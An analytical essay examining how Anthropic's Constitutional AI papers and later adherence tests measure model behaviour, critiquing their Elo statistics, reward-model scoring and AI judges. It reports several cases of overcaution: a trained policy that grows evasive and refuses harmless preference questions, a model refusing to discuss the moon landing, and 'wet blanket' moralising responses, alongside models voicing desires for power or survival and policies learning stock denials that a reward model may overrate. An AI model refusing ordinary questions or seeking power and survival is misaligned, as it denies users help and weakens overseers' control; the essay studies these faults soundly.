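In 2022 Anthropic compared training on a constitution with training on human labels. Its researchers later worked on two papers that compared different constitutions. Both report Elo scores from the same kind of live crowdworker test.

### One idea in place of a list

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn to behave well from little more than the instruction to "do what's best for humanity". They were interested in subtle problems, such as a model saying that it wants power or survival.

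Their constitution is less general than that description suggests, because several of its nine principles address the problem directly. Under one of them, the AI labeller judges which response shows that the AI's preferences "prioritize the good of humanity over its own interests". A language model wrote the 97,706 training prompts from examples about power, self-preservation, self-replication, risk-taking and identity, so the training data concentrated on an AI's motives even though the principles didn't list those motives.

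The team trained three policies with 175 billion parameters. All three started from the same model, partly trained by RLHF to be helpful, and all three ran for 500 steps on the same prompts. Only the reward models differed:

| Reward model | Comparisons labelled by an AI | Comparisons labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity only | 97,706, using the "good for humanity" principles | None |
| Humanity plus helpfulness | The same 97,706 | 97,706 on helpfulness |
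| Regular constitutional | 97,706 on harmlessness, using the 2022 principles | 97,706 on helpfulness |

This comparison is better controlled than the one in 2022 because the starting point and training prompts are the same. However, the last two reward models differ in more than their principles. For the regular one, a 175-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, the labeller reasoned step by step, and the team clamped its probabilities to 40–60%. For the other, a much smaller model wrote the responses, the labeller answered directly, and the team turned its probabilities into plain choices. The 2022 paper found that the form of the labels changes the policy, so it could explain some of any difference in the results.

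Crowdworkers found the humanity-plus-helpfulness policy about as helpful as the regular constitutional one and nearly as harmless. This is encouraging because its reward model had no training comparisons about conventional harms such as illegal advice. But Kundu and colleagues don't say how many comparisons the workers made, so readers can't work out how large a gap the test could have missed.

The team also tested the reward models on 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful one. The humanity-only reward model matched those choices more often than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Requiring all four workers to agree removes nearly all the noise from the labels. If each worker picks the majority choice 75.5% of the time, a unanimous group of four is right about 99% of the time. This requirement also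 removes the hard cases, so the result applies to harms that most people recognise at once.

### Two measures of harm that disagree

The humanity-only policy had no human comparisons to keep it useful, and it became steadily less helpful. Kundu and colleagues measured its harmfulness in two ways. One was the crowdworkers' harmlessness Elo. The other was the fitted harm score from the 2022 paper, which runs from 0 to 4. The two gave nearly opposite rankings:

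| Policy | Harmlessness Elo from crowdworkers | Fitted harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity only | Level with the regular policy after 250 steps, but lower by the end | Least harmful |
| Humanity plus helpfulness | Nearly level with the regular policy | In between |
| Regular constitutional | Slightly ahead of humanity plus helpfulness | Most harmful of the three |

Kundu and colleagues blame evasiveness, which the fitted score may reward even though the workers were told to penalise it. Their samples support this. Asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, the humanity-only policy picks immortality at the start of training and after 100 steps, but after 250 steps it replies that it is "not able to answer questions about preferences". Many of its later answers begin with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to".

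The explanation is probably right, but the two measures also differ in other ways. The workers wrote their own messages, while the fitted score came from 64 fixed prompts. The model behind the fitted score was also trained on conversations with older assistants, so its scores may be wrong for a style of refusal that those assistants rarely used. Having people label a few hundred of the same responses as harmful, evasive or neither would have settled the question.

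The two measures would have led to different decisions. The last snapshot of the humanity-only policy was the safest by the fitted score, which favoured further training, but the policy's Elo score had already fallen. Both measures can be correct, because a snapshot that avoids answering most questions may do less harm and still lose to an earlier one when workers penalise evasion. Kundu and colleagues called the late snapshot over-trained and used the one from 250 steps in later tests. That seems the better choice for an assistant, although their immortality example shows that this snapshot was already refusing some harmless questions.

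### An Elo score without people

The paper also contains a chart of "trait Elo" scores, on which both humanity policies score much higher than the regular constitutional policy. The team had each policy answer 65 questions about power, survival and similar subjects 17 times each. They scored the answers with another reward model and converted the rewards to Elo points, without any human comparisons.

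A lead in trait Elo predicts people's choices only if people would agree with the reward model and the model's score gaps are calibrated. The paper tests neither condition on these answers. When Anthropic converted reward-model scores to Elo in the same way for its 2022 assistant, the predicted gains were larger than those measured from crowdworkers' choices.

The reward model behind the chart is also similar to the one that trained the humanity policies. The same kind of pretrained model labelled the comparisons for both, the same small model wrote the responses, and the training prompts covered overlapping subjects. If both reward models overrate a stock denial of having any desires, the policies will learn to produce it and the chart will show an improvement. Some of the scoring model's principles were also a matter of taste. One was to choose the response "most consistent with Parfit's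 views on identity", meaning the philosopher Derek Parfit.

The chart could also mislead a reader in two other ways. The team chose the 65 questions because its fully trained helpful-only model had repeatedly failed them, which puts that model at a disadvantage against any other. The shaded bands run from the average of the lowest-scoring answers to the average of the highest-scoring ones, so they show how much the answers varied. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as more answers are sampled, these bands would widen.

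Multiple-choice tests give better evidence for the same claim because they can be scored without a reward model. The humanity policies chose answers that expressed a wish for power, survival or wealth significantly less often than the other policies did. On a second set of tests, which asked whether the model would say a given statement, the humanity policies answered "No" to nearly everything. Kundu and colleagues concluded that this format was not very useful for these models, because "No" could mean either disagreement or having no opinion.

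### A constitution from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked who should write the principles. The researchers, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and the voting software sorted them into two groups with different opinions. The researchers then ranked the proposals by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a proposal, it scored 0.72. This kept out proposals that one group liked and the other rejected.

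The researchers turned the top statements into a "Public" constitution and trained one model on it. They trained a second model on the "Standard" constitution that Anthropic used for Claude. About half the ideas appear in both, but the Public version puts more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models had the same pretraining, helpfulness data, prompts, settings and random seeds and differed only in their constitutions, which makes this the best-controlled comparison in the three Constitutional AI papers.

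Raters then compared these two models and Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product, with 500 comparisons for each pair. The Elo scores below set Claude Instant at zero:

| | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0.0 |
| "Harmfulness" in the paper's table, harmlessness in its text | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0.0 |

The Standard model's 22-point lead in the second row means raters would pick it over the Public model about 53% of the time. The 2-point difference in helpfulness corresponds to 50.3%.

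It is unclear whether the 22-point difference means the Standard model is more harmful or less harmful. The table labels the row "Harmfulness", which would make it more harmful. The text treats the scores as harmlessness and calls the difference "only just statistically significant", but the conclusion is that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. The scores most likely measure harmlessness, since the rest of the paper uses that word and raters picked the response they preferred. The "Harmfulness" label could still be correct, because Anthropic's red-teaming workers had once picked the more harmful response.

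### What the ± stands for

The paper doesn't define its ± figures, but the sample size gives a way to check them. With three models and 500 comparisons per pair, the joint fit estimates each Elo gap as precisely as 750 direct comparisons would. The standard error of each gap should be about $347/\sqrt{750} = 12.7$ points, larger than the 8.9 the paper reports.

The table below tries four possible meanings. The last column shows how many comparisons per pair each would require.

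| If ±8.9 is | Standard error of the 22-point gap | Size of the gap in standard errors | Comparisons needed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error of a single model's score | 12.6 | 1.7 | About 500 |
| One standard error of the gap from Claude Instant | 8.9 | 2.5 | About 1,000 |
| The 95% margin of a single model's score | 6.4 | 3.4 | About 2,000 |
| The 95% margin of the gap from Claude Instant | 4.5 | 4.8 | About 3,900 |

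Only the first meaning fits the 500 comparisons that Huang and colleagues report. If that meaning is correct, the 22-point gap has a 95% interval from about −3 to 47 and isn't statistically significant. The researchers may have called it significant because the two printed ranges, −8.9 to 8.9 and 13.1 to 30.9, don't overlap. That reasoning would be sound for 95% intervals, but ranges of one standard error can be well apart even when the difference isn't significant.

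Raters also made several comparisons in each conversation, so the true error is probably larger.

### Finding no difference and showing equivalence

Huang and colleagues state in their abstract that the two models performed equivalently on helpfulness and harmlessness. The Standard model's helpfulness score is 2 points higher, with a 95% interval from about −23 to 27, so raters might prefer it anywhere from 47% to 54% of the time. The test shows that neither model is far ahead, but the results are consistent with either a tie or a modest lead.

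To show that two models are equivalent, a developer has to choose the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then check that every plausible value of the gap is within that limit. Suppose the limit is 20 points either way. The models pass the standard test if a 90% interval, 1.645 standard errors on each side, fits between −20 and 20. Here the interval extends 21 points on each side, so they would have failed even if the measured gap had been zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when the models are equal, the team would have needed about 1,700 comparisons per pair.

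The models are even harder to call equivalent on harmlessness. They differ if the gap is statistically significant, as reported in the text, and if it isn't, the Standard model could still be ahead by more than 40 points.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, did show a difference between the models. Its questions can't be answered from the context provided, so it can test whether a model falls back on a stereotype. The Public model was less biased than the Standard one on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large drop for disability. If the models were equally biased and the dimensions independent, the chance of one of them being less biased on all nine would be 1 in 256. The dimensions probably aren't independent, and the team trained only one model on each constitution, so a second pair of training runs would strengthen the evidence.

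BBQ had two advantages over the raters. Both models answered the same fixed questions, and every question concerned the behaviour BBQ measures. Raters talked about whatever they liked, and most of their conversations probably didn't involve anything on which the constitutions disagree. If the models behave differently in 10% of conversations, and raters prefer one model 70% of the time in those and are evenly split in the rest, its overall win rate is 52%. That is a lead of 14 Elo points, which the rater comparison would usually miss.

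The researchers' examples show that such differences exist. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often users would notice one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution, and suggest designing future tests around each constitution's content.

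### From preference to adherence

Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 follows that suggestion, usually with an AI model as the judge. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on Anthropic's published principles. For each of 58 principles, another Llama 3 model compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with the original model's, and picked the answer to each prompt that followed the principle better.

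The fine-tuned model won only 45.5% of these comparisons on average. It won 63% on avoiding aggression and 62% on caution about medical advice, but 26% on friendliness and 23% on ethical sensitivity. With 300 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of up to 6 points, so the average's difference from 50% might be due to chance, but the differences at the extremes are not. On separate safety benchmarks, the same model clearly beat the original. A developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have missed that, in the judge's view, training on the constitution had made the model worse at following parts of it.

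The training data may be partly responsible. Kyrychenko and colleagues used response pairs from Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data without rewriting them, and many of those responses were non-answers. A model that learned from them could easily become more cautious and less friendly. However, the trained model did better on a test of exaggerated caution, which counts against this explanation.

Human preferences had a smaller part in the study. The researchers used them before training to see which principles led the AI judge to make the same choices as people. Across 185 principles, the judge matched people 57.8% of the time on average. A low match means that a win rate from such a judge can't replace one from people. It isn't necessarily an error, because the response that best respects privacy, for example, may not be the one people like best.

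Other projects also use comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model, but with models as judges instead of people. In *EigenBench* (2025), each model in a group is both judge and contestant, and the judges compare responses using a constitution's criteria. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests models against the 75 clauses of the public constitution from Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 ranks all the responses to each question five times, and the researchers convert the rankings into 30,000 pairwise preferences for the Bradley–Terry fit. Those preferences are far from independent, because one ranking of five responses produces ten pairs and repeated rankings by the same judge are mostly the same. Error bars for the resulting model ranking should therefore come from resampling the questions.

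Some of this work still uses people to check the judge or the answer key. *Reflect* (2026) had 50 people rate how well responses followed a set of principles, and found GPT-4.1's ratings "reasonably consistent" with theirs. Instead of preferences, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions whose answers follow from the constitution. A strong language model with the constitution in its prompt got 98.3% of a 240-question sample right, so the answers seem well defined. Human reviewers also checked some of the questions, but each saw a different set of 20, so the study can't measure whether two people would agree.

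AI judges of this kind also supply rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a "constitution judge" to score responses during reinforcement learning. If the same judge then evaluated the finished model, its scores would have the same weakness as trait Elo, because the model was trained to raise them.

### How Anthropic tests Claude now

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for the model to read. It discusses Claude in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom", and is very different from a list of short instructions for choosing between responses. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to create synthetic data and rank responses, and that the document relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules. That makes adherence harder to score, because careful readers may disagree about what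 a principle requires in a particular case.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, now include direct tests of adherence to the constitution. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the test used for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes an AI investigator that is briefed on 40 areas of the constitution and invents situations in which following it would mean acting differently from a generically well-behaved model. Each conversation gets scores from −3, for a clear violation, to +3. This test deals with the problem that hid any differences in the 2024 test, because the constitution affects how the model should act in every conversation.

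In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had improved on Sonnet 4.6 in constitutional adherence but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The 2022 constitutional models had a similar fault, so this tendency is worth measuring separately from adherence.

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a broader audit. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions per model, based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a separate judge model scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models and often hard to interpret on their own, a limit they share with Elo scores. The scores also depend on the judge, which may overlook the same faults as the model if both were trained towards the same constitution.

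The September card still reports Elo scores, but for professional work. On GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, Fable 5.1 scored 1,853 and Claude Opus 5 scored 1,824, a gap that predicts a 54% win rate for Fable 5.1. The card describes the method only as "blind pairwise comparisons". For AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, it states that a panel of AI models judges the results.

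All three Constitutional AI papers reported Elo scores for helpfulness or harmlessness based on crowdworkers' choices, but none of these publications from 2025 and 2026 does. The contents list of the September card has no section on such scores. Crowdworkers still compare responses for Anthropic, but it is unclear from the card whether anyone turns their choices into Elo scores or uses them to choose between snapshots. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it still runs such tests internally.
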